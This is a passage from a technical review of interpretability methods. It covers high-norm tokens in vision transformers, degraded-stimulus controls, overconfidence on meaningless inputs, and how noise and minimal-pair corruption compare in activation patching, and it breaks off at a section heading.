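Wang, Zhang and Salzmann (2024), in *SINDER*, looked to the network's weights for the cause of high-norm patches. On 500 photographs, these patches in the largest DINOv2 had an average norm of 434.0, compared with 57.6 for the rest, and their vectors all pointed in nearly the same direction. High-norm patches within an image were on average 3.1 degrees apart, compared with 72.8 degrees for all patches in an image. The average high-norm vectors of two different images were 5.5 degrees apart.

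They explain this with linear algebra. If each layer is roughly a multiplication by a matrix, a long series of layers stretches any vector most along one direction. They calculated this direction from the weights alone, and after layer 20 it lay very close to the observed one. The calculation predicts the direction of high-norm vectors but not which patches will acquire them, and a degraded image might change which patches those are.

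From the nearly constant direction, Wang and colleagues conclude that these tokens contain almost no information about the image, which contradicts Darcet and colleagues. The two sets of measurements are compatible, however. Two vectors of length 434 that are 5.5 degrees apart differ by

2 × 434 × sin(2.75°) ≈ 42

That is almost three quarters of the length of an ordinary token. A linear classifier can ignore the large constant part and use the remainder, so a token can point almost the same way in every image and still distinguish types of aircraft.

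### Masking the massive patches

Lu, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Artifacts and Attention Sinks*, tested the effect of removing high-norm patches partway through a network. CLIP ViT-L/14 usually has two or three of them among its 256 patches. The team masked the strongest one from layer 9 onwards and looked for sinks at layer 13, counting a patch as a sink if the class token attended to it more than to itself.

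Each time Lu and colleagues masked a sink, another patch became massive and replaced it. The replacements came in a rough order, and a patch became massive only after they had masked enough of the patches ahead of it. They call these dormant candidates "artifact tokens".

They attribute the order to competition. In layers 9 and 10, the information that one candidate patch passes to another through attention tends to point against the receiving patch's vector, which shrinks it. The feed-forward blocks then magnify small differences in norm, and by layers 11 and 12 a few patches have larger norms than the rest. The measurements of which patches shrink which others are only correlational, but the masking experiment is direct evidence that the existing massive patches limit the growth of others.

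Masking has a different effect in the last layers, where substitute sinks don't have time to form. When the team detected the sinks in earlier layers and replaced them in the last layers with nearby ordinary tokens, CLIP ranked the correct photograph first for 37.5% of captions, up from 35.3%. The class token's final vector therefore depends on the sinks, even though they cover only about 1% of the picture.

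### What degrading an image could do

If high-norm patches tend to occur in redundant regions, any manipulation that changes which regions are redundant could move them. Blurring makes neighbouring patches more alike, so more of them should become candidates for high norms. Phase scrambling has nearly the opposite effect on a photograph of an object against a plain sky, because it spreads detail over the whole frame and leaves no region plain.

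The effect of pixel noise is harder to predict. Neighbouring patches of independent noise have no pattern in common, but the matrix E may average out much of the noise and make their tokens nearly identical. In ordinary photographs, plain patches usually resemble their neighbours, so it is hard to tell which of these properties gives a patch a high norm. Shuffling tiles that match the patch grid could show which one does, because it changes a patch's neighbours but not its pixels.

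The competition Lu and colleagues describe might keep the number of massive patches fairly steady even as their positions change. If the number did change, averages could change a lot. Suppose the norms are those Wang and colleagues measured, and a unit has a value of 200 on high-norm patches and 1 on all others.

| Patches with a high norm | Mean norm over all patches | Mean value of the unit |
|---|---|---|
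| 0% | 57.6 | 1.0 |
| 1.2% | 62.1 | 3.4 |
| 2.4% | 66.5 | 5.7 |
| 4.7% | 75.4 | 10.4 |

The third row has about the same share of high-norm patches as Darcet and colleagues found in photographs. If scrambling halved that share, the unit's average would fall by 41%, and a localiser could mistake it for a unit that responds to objects. Averaging over more images would not help, because high-norm patches nearly always point the same way and so would affect the same units in every image.

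Recording only the class token avoids this averaging problem. The class token also seems fairly robust to a change in the location of the high norms, judging by Jiang and colleagues' experiment with the blank token. But that experiment moved the high norms out of the image. If scrambling moved them onto an informative patch, the network would lose some of what that patch contains. Jiang and colleagues used this loss to defend against misleading words pasted onto photographs. Moving the high norms onto the words improved robustness to the attack by 43%.

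Registers remove the uncertainty about location, but unlike a BOS token, a register attends to the whole input, so its vector can change with the image.

### The nearest measurements

No published study seems to have counted high-norm patches in blurred, scrambled or noisy images. The risk is therefore inferred from how these patches behave in photographs, with some support from experiments on other unusual inputs.

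In *Denoising Vision Transformers*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2024) gave DINOv2 an all-zero input. Every patch then has the same content, so the tokens differ only in their position embeddings. The output map had much the same blotchy pattern as the map for a photograph of a cat. A DINOv2 model trained without position embeddings did not produce this pattern. In a video, the blotches stayed in roughly the same places as the scene changed.

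As with repeated tokens in GPT-2, the position embeddings keep identical patches distinct, which may be why the pattern survives an empty input. However, Yang and colleagues compared the maps by eye and did not count high-norm patches. They also found similar patterns in small models where no patch had an extreme norm, so the blotches may be partly separate from high-norm patches. This would explain why the blotches stay in place while massive activations move from image to image. Position alone can therefore produce some of the spatial structure in maps of responses to degraded images.

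*Robustness Tokens* (2025) compared a photograph with an adversarial copy, in which small, deliberately chosen pixel changes mislead the model. In OpenCLIP and DINOv2, the largest activations at many layers differed between the two versions. A picture can therefore keep its visible layout and still produce different massive activations, as the OOD reading requires. But the comparison used a single image, and adversarial changes are optimised to disrupt the network, unlike the scrambling used to make control images.

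Registers may also respond to unfamiliar images. *Leveraging Registers in Vision Transformers for Robust Adaptation* (2025) reports that using register vectors as additional features raised accuracy on out-of-distribution images by 2–4% and cut false positives in anomaly detection by 2–3%. These gains could come from general image information in the registers, so they don't establish that registers react specifically to unfamiliarity.

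### Phase-scrambled lettering as a matched control

A researcher can scramble one small part of a picture and leave the rest intact. Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026) did this in *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* to test whether image models learn what written words mean. They printed 1,481 words and names and 80 invented words on the same 96 photographs, none of which already contained text. Each image had a control with the same background, position, colour and backing panel, but with a phase-scrambled patch replacing the letters within the same rectangle.

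The scrambled controls match the originals' Fourier amplitudes closely but not exactly. The researchers scrambled the opacity mask, which sets how strongly the text colour covers each pixel, rescaled the result to the original mean and standard deviation, and then clipped values outside the possible range. Clipping can alter the amplitudes that phase scrambling should preserve, as can an earlier step that discards the imaginary part of the inverse Fourier transform.

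For each word w, the team averaged the difference between the two versions over the backgrounds:

d_w = (1/96) Σₛ [f(xₛ with w) − f(xₛ with scrambled w)]

Here xₛ is a background and f is the network's final summary vector, which for most of the models is the class token. They then subtracted m, the average of d_w over the whole vocabulary, a step called centring:

τ_w = d_w − m

They used τ_w to test whether related words lie close together. The table gives the percentage of words whose partner was among their ten nearest neighbours out of 1,560 candidates.

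| Model | Country and capital | Synonyms | Words one letter apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-H | 60.0 | 6.0 | 60.7 |
| DINOv3-7B | 60.0 | 10.0 | 62.0 |
| CLIP-B | 55.0 | 20.0 | 85.3 |
| DINOv2-G | 0.0 | 1.3 | 36.7 |
| Untrained network | 1.7 | 0.7 | 33.3 |

CLIP learned from captions, but the DINOv3 models trained only on images. Similar spelling can't explain their match for capitals, because the untrained network finds similarly spelled words fairly often but capitals hardly ever. Gjølbye and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned these associations from writing in their training photographs or from the scenes around it.

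### The component that all the words share

Before centring, the differences for all the words look much alike. Their average squared norm splits exactly into two parts:

average of ‖d_w‖² = ‖m‖² + average of ‖τ_w‖²

The shared part, ‖m‖², accounts for a median of 88% of the total across fourteen models, including the untrained one, and ranges from 27% in CLIP-B to 93% in DINOv2-G. At 88%, m is about 2.7 times as long as the typical word-specific part. If all the differences had the same length, the average cosine similarity between the differences for two words would also be 0.88, so any two words would seem closely related.

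Nothing in these figures identifies what m represents. Let L be the average change in the summary vector when intact lettering appears on a bare background, and C the average change when the scrambled patch appears there. Then

m = L − C

A network that responds strongly to lettering and very little to the scrambled patch has a large L and a small C, so m means roughly "lettering is present". Another network could produce an m of the same length by responding only weakly to the letters and strongly to the scrambled patch, a cloudy rectangle pasted onto a photograph. Its L is small and its C is large, so m means "the control looks odd".

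DINOv2-G has the largest shared component but doesn't detectably encode which words belong together, so a stronger response to intact than to scrambled lettering doesn't imply that a network can read. The network may still detect letters as a kind of texture. CLIP-B's low figure of 27% is also ambiguous. Because it is a proportion, it could be low because the reaction to the control is weak or because the word-specific part is large.

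The team also prepared the 96 backgrounds without any overlay, so L and C can be estimated separately. A large C would weaken the interpretation that m represents lettering. It would not prove that the network reacts to strangeness, because any coloured rectangle, familiar or not, covers part of the picture and changes the summary vector.

### What centring removes

Centring removes m whatever its cause. If the network responds the same way to every scrambled patch, centring removes that response from τ_w completely, along with the effect of the backgrounds, which are the same for all words. The scrambled control then contributes very little to the comparison between words. Gjølbye and colleagues report reaching the same qualitative conclusions without subtracting it. Their evidence on word meaning is therefore largely unaffected by any OOD artefact in the control.

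Centring does not remove a reaction that varies from word to word. Long words have wider scrambled patches, so if wider patches are further out of distribution for the network, long words will resemble one another in τ_w for a reason unrelated to meaning. To control for this when testing whether nouns and brand names cluster by category, the team shuffled the category labels among words of similar length 2,000 times. In DINOv3-H, DINOv3-7B and CLIP-B, the real labels produced stronger clustering than every shuffle.

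Centring also makes each word's vector depend on the rest of the vocabulary. The study used a separate list of 200 ImageNet class names, 43 of which were also in the main vocabulary. The images of those 43 words were identical in both lists, but their centred vectors differed.

The larger problem is that centring discards the response to lettering as such. A researcher looking for units that detect lettering needs m, because each of its coordinates is one unit's average difference between intact and scrambled text. The language localiser of AlKhamissi and colleagues likewise ranks units by their average difference between sentences and non-words, scaled by its uncertainty. Centring the data in the same way would make every unit's average difference zero, so the localiser couldn't rank them. Centring can remove a constant reaction to the control from a comparison among intact stimuli, but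 it can't separate F from O in the contrast between intact and degraded stimuli.

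## Confident outputs on meaningless inputs

When an internal difference between intact and degraded stimuli is ambiguous, the network's output doesn't reliably show whether the network needed the missing level, because networks respond to damaged input in at least four ways. In a confident error, the network assigns high probability to an answer that the input doesn't support. With indifference, the output stays the same because it never depended on the missing structure. In recovery, the network reconstructs the original and answers from that. In a retreat to a default, it gives roughly the answer that would be best on average without any input. A correct answer about a scrambled sentence may therefore come from indifference or from recovery, which involve very different internal processing.

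### Images bred to fool a classifier

Confident errors became widely known through fooling images, which people can't recognise but a classifier labels with near certainty. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, made such images with an evolutionary algorithm. They started from random pixels, changed some of them at random, and kept a new version whenever the network gave it a higher probability for some class than any earlier image. In fewer than 50 generations, this produced unrecognisable images that a network trained to recognise handwritten digits classified with 99.99% confidence.

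The same search was much less successful with a network trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence was 21.59%, although images for 45 classes reached 99% or more. The search keeps only improvements, so the noise it started from can't have scored higher than the final images. These images are therefore evidence that confident errors exist and that a search can find them, but not that a network is usually confident about noise.

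Nguyen and colleagues had more success when a small auxiliary network generated the pictures, which made them symmetrical and repetitive. Median confidence reached 88.11%. Many of these images contained a characteristic part of the object, such as red stitching on white for a baseball. Removing extra copies of a repeated pattern often lowered the confidence slightly. In such cases the network is responding to a feature that is in the picture but is not enough to identify the object. A photograph cut into shuffled tiles also keeps its textures, so high confidence on it may reflect those textures and have little to do with distance from the training data.

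### Confidence along a ray

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that some confident errors are unavoidable in a large class of networks. These networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. For any given pattern of ReLUs outputting zero, the whole network is an affine function, meaning it multiplies the input by a matrix and adds a constant. There are finitely many patterns, so the network divides the input space into finitely many regions and is affine in each.

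Now take an input x and multiply it by an ever larger scale α. The points αx form a ray from the origin. Each region is convex, which means that a straight line can't leave it and come back. The ray can therefore cross only finitely many boundaries before it enters a region and stays there. From that point on, the score (or logit) of class k is

f_k(αx) = α (v_k · x) + a_k

where v_k is the row of the region's matrix for class k and a_k is a constant. The gap between the best class and any other grows in proportion to α, and softmax turns an ever larger gap into a probability that tends to 1. The theorem needs only that no two classes have identical rows in a region, and it holds for almost every direction x.

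With two classes and a gap of 0.5α, the confidence is

1 / (1 + e^(−0.5α))

The predicted class has a probability of 62% at scale 1, 92% at scale 5 and 99.3% at scale 10. Scaling adds no evidence for either class, because each point on the ray is the same pattern with larger numbers. In a related result, *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) shows that the predictions of simple trained ReLU networks become linear along any direction from the origin.

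Hein and colleagues tested the theorem by multiplying the pixel values of random noise images by increasing factors until a classifier was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST, 8.1 and 9.9 for networks trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 28.1 for one trained on the house numbers of SVHN. They also proved that radial basis function networks, whose scores depend on how close an input is to stored examples, give every class nearly equal confidence far from the data. Overconfidence far from the data is therefore a result of how ReLU networks are built.

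### Why degraded stimuli seldom lie on such a ray

Control images and texts are seldom scaled-up versions of other inputs. Shuffling the tiles of a photograph moves the pixel values without changing them, so the input vector keeps the same length. Phase scrambling preserves the amplitudes and therefore the length, apart from any clipping. Hein and colleagues point out that their theorem doesn't directly apply to images, because pixel values have a fixed range.

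The theorem is even less relevant to text. Scrambling a sentence only reorders its words, which does not correspond to increasing α.

Most transformers also contain normalisation layers, such as RMSNorm, that cancel scale. If the last step before the output is an RMSNorm, the final vector h̃ has length √d whatever the input, leaving learned multipliers aside. The gap between the scores of classes k and j then satisfies

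|(w_k − w_j) · h̃| ≤ ‖w_k − w_j‖ √d

where w_k and w_j are the output weights for the two classes. The right-hand side doesn't depend on the input, so confidence can't approach 1 without limit. It can still be very high, because a gap of 7 is enough for 99.9% confidence between two classes. Confident errors remain possible in such networks, but this theorem doesn't predict them. Batch normalisation, common in older image networks, doesn't offer the same protection. After training it multiplies and shifts by fixed amounts, so the network is still affine in each region.

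Hein and colleagues also measured confidence on noise with normal pixel values. Half of these images were photographs or digits with their pixels shuffled, and half had random pixel values. The team blurred both kinds, then stretched the contrast to the full range. The table gives the average confidence in per cent.

| Training set | Classes | Real test images | Noise | Noise, after extra training on noise |
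|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 99.1 | 46.3 | 10.0 |
| SVHN | 10 | 98.0 | 72.0 | 10.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 94.9 | 82.5 | 10.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 75.1 | 61.4 | 1.0 |

The ordinary networks are far too confident about noise, but always less confident than about real images. For the last column, the team added noise images to the training set and penalised any confident answer to them. The networks then gave every class about the same probability, while their error on real images barely changed (8.87% for both CIFAR-10 networks). Two networks that recognise photographs equally well can therefore have confidences of 82.5% and 10% on the same kind of noise. The fix was narrow, because when the team searched for small changes to the noise images that would raise confidence, even the CIFAR-10 network with extra training reached 98.5%.

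### Retreat to a default answer

The drop in confidence on noise fits a pattern that Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found in eight datasets. As inputs became less like the training data, the networks' outputs moved towards what the paper calls the optimal constant solution, the single output c that minimises the average training loss when the network has to ignore its input:

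c* = argmin_c (1/N) Σᵢ L(c, yᵢ)

Here yᵢ is the correct answer for training example i, L is the loss, and N is the number of examples. For an ordinary classifier, c* gives each class a probability equal to its share of the training labels.

The team measured each test set's distance from the training set by training a simple classifier to tell the two apart. A score of 0.5 means the classifier could not distinguish them, and a score of 1 means it always could. Higher scores were associated with outputs closer to c*, across several loss functions and in both image and text networks.

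Kang, Setlur and colleagues trace this to the later layers, whose weights respond mainly to a few directions that training inputs occupy. Vectors from unfamiliar inputs lie partly outside those directions, so they shrink as they pass through the layers. The output then comes mostly from the biases, constants that each layer adds whatever the input, and the biases alone produce something close to c*. The same trends appeared in small networks with batch or layer normalisation.

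Inputs far from the training data more often produce a weaker internal signal and a vaguer output than a confident wrong answer. Adversarial images are an exception, and produced larger norms in the later layers than the original images did. Impulse noise, which sets scattered pixels to extreme values, also raised the norm in a network that estimates age from faces. The network's age estimates rose too, and the team suspects that it responded to the rough texture as it would to wrinkles. Blurring the same faces lowered the norm.

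The evidence for text is thin. It comes from a single dataset of Amazon reviews, which are ordinary prose rather than scrambled sentences or non-words. The team also kept only the out-of-distribution reviews that the model had misclassified. Classifiers tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this selection alone would bring the outputs closer to the default.

A default answer can look confident. If 95% of a classifier's training emails were legitimate, its default is to call any message legitimate with 95% confidence, which on a string of non-words would look like a confident error. The default also depends on the loss. The team set up a ten-class task with a reward of 1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. A network that predicts these rewards has a default prediction of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining, so it abstained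 increasingly often as the images got noisier. A standard classifier facing the same rewards almost never abstained.

### The randomness floor

For a language model, the best constant output is the overall frequency of each token in its training text. Hryszko (2026), in *The Randomness Floor*, measured how far models' predictions stay from a uniform distribution when the prompt has little or no meaning. The measure, entropic deviation, is

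ED = 1 − H(p) / log V

where p is the model's distribution over the next token, V is the size of the vocabulary, and H(p) = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ is the entropy, which is highest when all tokens are equally likely. ED is 0 for a uniform distribution and 1 when a single token has all the probability.

Five kinds of prompt counted as neutral. The table gives the mean ED for three transformers with 27 to 70 billion parameters.

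| Prompt | Mean ED |
|---|---|
| Random characters | 0.268 |
| Nonsense syllables, such as "bla mup ziq fon" | 0.286 |
| An instruction to be random | 0.308 |
| A stub such as "The" | 0.312 |
| Empty | 0.314 |
| Wikipedia, news, fiction and code (for comparison) | 0.338 |

The neutral prompts together produced 87% to 89% as much deviation as meaningful text. Hryszko concludes that most of the deviation is built into the weights, and that no prompt can push a model's predictions below a certain level of order.

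A simple calculation, which the paper suggests but doesn't carry out, gives an estimate of the ED of a pure default. Token frequencies in natural text roughly follow Zipf's law, in which the probability of the r-th most common token is proportional to 1/r. For a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, this distribution has an entropy of about 8.20, compared with a maximum of 11.92, so its ED is about 0.31, which is very close to the measured floor.

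The match may be a coincidence, however. A model that kept predicting the same frequencies would have the same ED at every position, but these models' ED had an average standard deviation of 0.44 within a generated text. For values between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.30, the largest possible standard deviation is √(0.30 × 0.70), or about 0.46. ED must therefore have been close to 0 or 1 at nearly every position, and close to 0 at most of them, with tens of thousands of tokens about equally likely. A large model that writes readable text rarely produces such flat distributions. The study may have recorded the distributions incorrectly, and someone should replicate the figures before anyone relies on the level of the floor.

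The set-up also dilutes the effect of the prompt, because each value is an average over about 500 generated tokens, and after the first few the model was mostly continuing its own text. The transformers in the main comparison had all been instruction-tuned (given extra training to answer requests), and such a model may well reply to nonsense with an ordinary sentence. Highly structured text can therefore follow a meaningless prompt, but the study can't show how structured the model's first prediction after the prompt is.

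### Indifference to word order

A network can also give the right answer on damaged input because its task doesn't require what was removed. In 2021 several groups found that language models often kept their answers when the words of a sentence were out of order. *Unnatural Error Correction* (Cao, Kojima and colleagues, 2023) summarises this work and gives the example of natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. *Computation Mechanism Behind LLM Position Generalization* (2025) also cites a study in which models trained on scrambled text from the start performed about as well as normal ones.

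These results seemed to suggest that the models didn't use word order, but the results depended on the task. *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity* (2026) notes that in a 2020 study, scrambling did impair models' ability to fill in a hidden word. A reader can tell that a review is negative from the words "dull", "far", "too" and "long" in any order, but guessing a missing word usually takes more than knowing which other words are in the sentence.

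More recent models show the same dependence on a larger scale. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. They damaged a model's own chain, gave it back, and supplied the start of the reply so that the model had to answer at once. The table gives accuracy in per cent on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems with whole-number answers, and CodeElo, which requires working programs.

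| Task | Model | Intact chain | Words shuffled | Random words | No chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | OLMo-3.1-32B | 78.00 | 77.67 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| AIME 2025 | GPT-OSS-120B | 91.33 | 62.21 | 3.33 | 4.00 |
| AIME 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88.67 | 89.67 | 2.67 | 0.00 |
| CodeElo | OLMo-3.1-32B | 55.91 | 0.25 | 14.78 | 7.64 |
| CodeElo | GPT-OSS-120B | 50.25 | 31.06 | 21.32 | 21.81 |
| CodeElo | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 63.48 | 27.21 | 20.59 | 0.00 |

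Shuffling the words in the chain barely lowered OLMo's score in mathematics but eliminated almost all of it in programming. A mathematical answer is a single number that the chain usually contains, so the model can still find it after shuffling, whereas a program depends on the order that shuffling destroys. On graduate-level science questions, shuffling lowered the three models' scores by between 9 and 16 points. A version of OLMo without instruction tuning scored 78.33% on AIME with shuffled words, so the tolerance for shuffling doesn't come from being trained to reason.

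Chen and colleagues describe the random words in one control as a sample from the word frequencies of the reasoning chain. A sample from the same chain would contain nearly the same words in nearly the same proportions as the shuffled version, so it's hard to see why the shuffled version should give 78% and the random words 0%. The gap would make sense if the sample came from many chains pooled together, because the right number would then usually be missing.

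The experiment also shows that letting models write at length can hide damage to the chain. When the team removed the chain entirely but set no limit on how much the models wrote, OLMo still solved 28% of the AIME problems and DeepSeek 46%, because they worked through the problems again. Both models scored zero when they had to answer immediately.

### Recovery of the original

GPT-4 could repair text that most people would find unreadable. Cao and colleagues took sentences from news published between March and August 2023, too recent for the models to have memorised, and scrambled the letters within each word. "Jon Rahm won the 2023 Masters", for example, became "oJn amRh wno het 2023 Meatsrs". They measured recovery by edit distance, the number of single-letter changes needed to turn one string into another. GPT-4 reduced the edit distance between the scrambled text and the original by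 over 95%.

In a second test, the models had to answer questions about the scrambled text. The team scored each model on a scale from 0% (its accuracy when random letters replaced the words) to 100% (its accuracy with the original text). GPT-4 scored 87.8%. Other models of the time did reasonably well if the first and last letters of each word stayed in place, but much worse when all the letters moved. On algebra word problems, fully scrambling the question lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 66.9% to 64.2% and GPT-3.5's from 52.8% to 29.9%.

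No published study seems to have repeated this test on the models of 2026. The closest is a harder and narrower task in *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (Kang, He and colleagues, 2026). They scrambled 3,543 fixed four-character expressions in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, each with only one accepted order, and asked twelve models to restore the order and explain the meaning. Without written reasoning, the models restored between 12% and 31% of the expressions. A random guess among the 23 other possible orders would succeed about 4% of the time. Written reasoning raised DeepSeek-V3.2 from 20% to 62% but lowered Qwen-3-8B from 16% to 13%.

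Kang, He and colleagues found that the models often explained an expression correctly while failing to restore its order. A researcher who asks only about meaning would therefore miss that the order is still lost. The result is consistent with GPT-4's success, since a four-character expression lacks the context that a news sentence provides. The models date from January 2026 or earlier, and stronger ones may do better.

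Models seem to start repairing scrambled words in their early layers. *Word Form Matters* (2025) measured how much attention the last token of a word pays to all the tokens of that word. In Llama-style models of different sizes, this attention was substantial for scrambled words from the first layer and minimal for intact ones. Part of the difference may arise because the measure sums attention over tokens, and scrambled words usually have more tokens. But the study also found signs in the lowest layers that the models were reconstructing the word's meaning, and in the smaller models this continued until late in the network.

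### Reading an internal contrast beside the output

When a network can repair scrambled words, the difference between a unit's responses to intact and scrambled sentences depends on the unit's layer. Suppose a unit in a late layer responds with 5 to a sentence with intact words and 2 when the words cannot be recovered. If earlier layers have repaired the words, the unit also responds with 5 to the scrambled version, so the difference is zero even though the unit responds to word meaning. Units in early layers may show a large difference because they do the repairing. A stronger model, which repairs more, could then appear to have fewer units for word meaning than a weaker one.

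When degrading the input doesn't change the output, the output can't show whether the network processes the missing level. Word order very probably left a trace in OLMo, given its programming scores, although its mathematics scores alone would suggest otherwise. If the network's internal state differs greatly but its answer stays the same, we can conclude only that this answer didn't depend on the difference, which could be functional or an artefact.

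A confident error can hide a functional effect. If a scrambled picture drives a unit for dogs as strongly as a real dog does, F and O cancel and the measured difference is zero. High confidence in "dog" for the scrambled picture could be a sign of this, but it could also come from fur texture that survived the scrambling.

Retreat to a default is the behaviour most likely to create a false localiser result. If unfamiliar input weakens the signal in later layers, many units there will respond less to the control than to the intact stimulus, whatever their function, and this is the difference a localiser is designed to detect. A likely sign of the retreat is that very different degraded inputs all produce much the same output, close to the average of the training labels. A vague output alone isn't enough to identify it, because a network that responded sensibly to a real loss of the relevant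 information would also produce one.

Averaging over stimuli can mix these behaviours. If a model recovers half of the scrambled items and answers them with 95% accuracy, but guesses between two options on the rest, its overall accuracy is 72.5%. Its internal responses would fall into two groups, and their average would describe neither. The overall accuracy is therefore not evidence of a moderate loss, or a moderate internal difference, on every item.

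## Noised inputs against minimal pairs in causal localisation

Comparing a network's responses to intact and degraded inputs can show where it reacts to missing structure, but not whether its answer depends on that reaction. Activation patching tests this by copying activations between two runs of the same network, one on a clean input and one on a corrupted input. The corrupted input serves as the comparison condition, like the non-word list in a localiser, so the way researchers corrupt it can affect which components they find.

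### Copying activations between runs

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes a procedure with three runs. The researcher first runs the model on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and stores its activations. The second run uses a corrupted prompt, for which the model no longer answers "Paris". The third run uses the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one component's activation with the stored clean value. If "Paris" returns, that component carries information needed for the answer. Repeating the third run for every component shows which ones are important.

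Researchers also copy activations in the other direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one, to see which replacements destroy the answer. Hanna and colleagues did this when they overwrote everything outside a circuit.

One way to measure the effect is the logit difference LD, the score of the correct answer minus the score of a rival such as "Rome". Zhang and Nanda normalise it:

effect = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

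An effect of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean result. The denominator is the difference in LD between the intact and corrupted inputs, so it can include an OOD artefact. Suppose corruption lowers LD from 10 to 2, and five of the eight lost points come from the missing fact and three from disruption by the strange input. A component that only repairs the disruption would have an effect of 3/8, or about 0.38, and would look important for recalling the fact.

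### Noise and replacement

Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing in 2022 to find where GPT models recall facts. They kept the prompt's text but added Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, which are the vectors that enter the first layer. The noise had three times the standard deviation of the embeddings. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) still uses this noise level.

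Noise of this strength leaves little of the original word. If the coordinates of an embedding have mean 0 and standard deviation s, those of the noise have standard deviation 3s. The sum is about √(1 + 9) = 3.16 times as long as an ordinary embedding, and its cosine similarity to the original is about 1/3.16, or 0.32. Normalisation can correct the length but not the direction. The new direction is unlikely to be close to that of any other word, and the model was never trained on such vectors.

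Symmetric token replacement instead swaps the key tokens for the same number of related tokens, so that "The Eiffel Tower is in" becomes "The Colosseum is in". The two prompts form a minimal pair. If every prompt in the dataset could equally well be the clean or the corrupted one, the two conditions have the same distribution, and any effect of distance from the training data cancels on average.

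The methods also differ in that noise removes information about the subject, whereas replacement supplies a different subject with its own answer, such as "Rome". A patched component therefore has to overcome evidence for that other answer after replacement, but not after noise. The two methods could give different results for this reason even if noise caused no OOD artefact.

### Where the two methods disagree

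Zhang and Nanda first compared the methods on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, using 145 pairs of prompts. They patched the feed-forward blocks at the subject's last token, five adjacent layers at a time. With noise, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16, which fits Meng and colleagues' claim that the model recalls facts in its early-middle layers. With replacement, the peak was hardly visible. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement.

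Patching several layers together exaggerates the peak further. Under the original noise method, windows of three, five and ten layers gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the summed effects of patching the same layers one by one. But for some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, replacement produced more concentrated effects than noise did, so Zhang and Nanda don't claim that noise inflates results in general.

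Zhang and Nanda's second comparison used a task with a known circuit. Given "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", GPT-2 small should answer "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues (2023) had identified the attention heads responsible. Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John", either with noise or by changing it to "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. They patched one head at a time over 500 prompts and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean. The table shows the detections when they measured the effect by the probability of the correct name.

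| Type of head | Role in the task | Found with replacement | Found with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name Mover | copies the name it attends to | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Duplicate Token | signals that a name has occurred before | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| S-Inhibition | steers Name Movers away from the repeated name | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Negative Name Mover | works against the correct name | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
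| Induction | helps to detect the repetition | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

Each method found six of the 13 heads, but not the same six. A fixed threshold exaggerates such disagreements because a head just below it counts as undetected. At least one disagreement also comes from measuring probability rather than from the noise. After replacement, the correct name had a probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. The second Negative Name Mover lowered it by 0.022, which was below the threshold of 0.027. After noise, the probability was 0.13, so a patch could lower it by more. When Zhang and Nanda measured the logit difference, which has no such floor, both methods found both Negative Name Movers.

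The choice of token to corrupt can matter even more. When the team corrupted the first two names instead of the repeated one, almost every combination of method and measure found all three Name Movers.

### Whether noise breaks the mechanism

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal operation as well as removing information. Their evidence, which they call tentative, comes from three observations on the names task.

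On clean prompts, a Duplicate Token head in the first layer attends from the second "John" to the first and helps the model. Noise largely removes this attention, and restoring the head's clean output then appears to make performance worse. The head reads the noised embedding directly, so one would expect noise to disturb this kind of component most.

The Name Movers also respond differently to replacement and noise. On clean prompts they give the correct name 58% of their attention on average. After replacement the pattern is the same with the names exchanged, while after noise they give 26% to one name and 21% to the other. Zhang and Nanda take this as a sign of a broken mechanism, but a working one could also produce it if the heads had no information about which name occurred twice. Replacing the second "John" with a third, unrelated name would help distinguish these explanations, because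 it also hides which name is the right answer but keeps the text ordinary.

The last observation is harder to explain by missing information alone. The S-Inhibition heads largely determine where the Name Movers attend, so restoring them should repair the answer. After replacement it did, with a normalised effect of 1.04. After noise the same patch had an effect of only 0.49, and the Name Movers' attention didn't return to normal. Something else in the noised run must therefore have interfered with the answer, as the OOD reading predicts, though this evidence comes from one task in one small model.

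The noise may even add information. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, found that eight models could identify which of two sentences had noise in its activations, usually with perfect accuracy when the noise was strong enough. They added the noise to the outputs of attention and feed-forward blocks rather than to embeddings, but the result suggests that a model may represent the corruption itself.

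### What later work has tested

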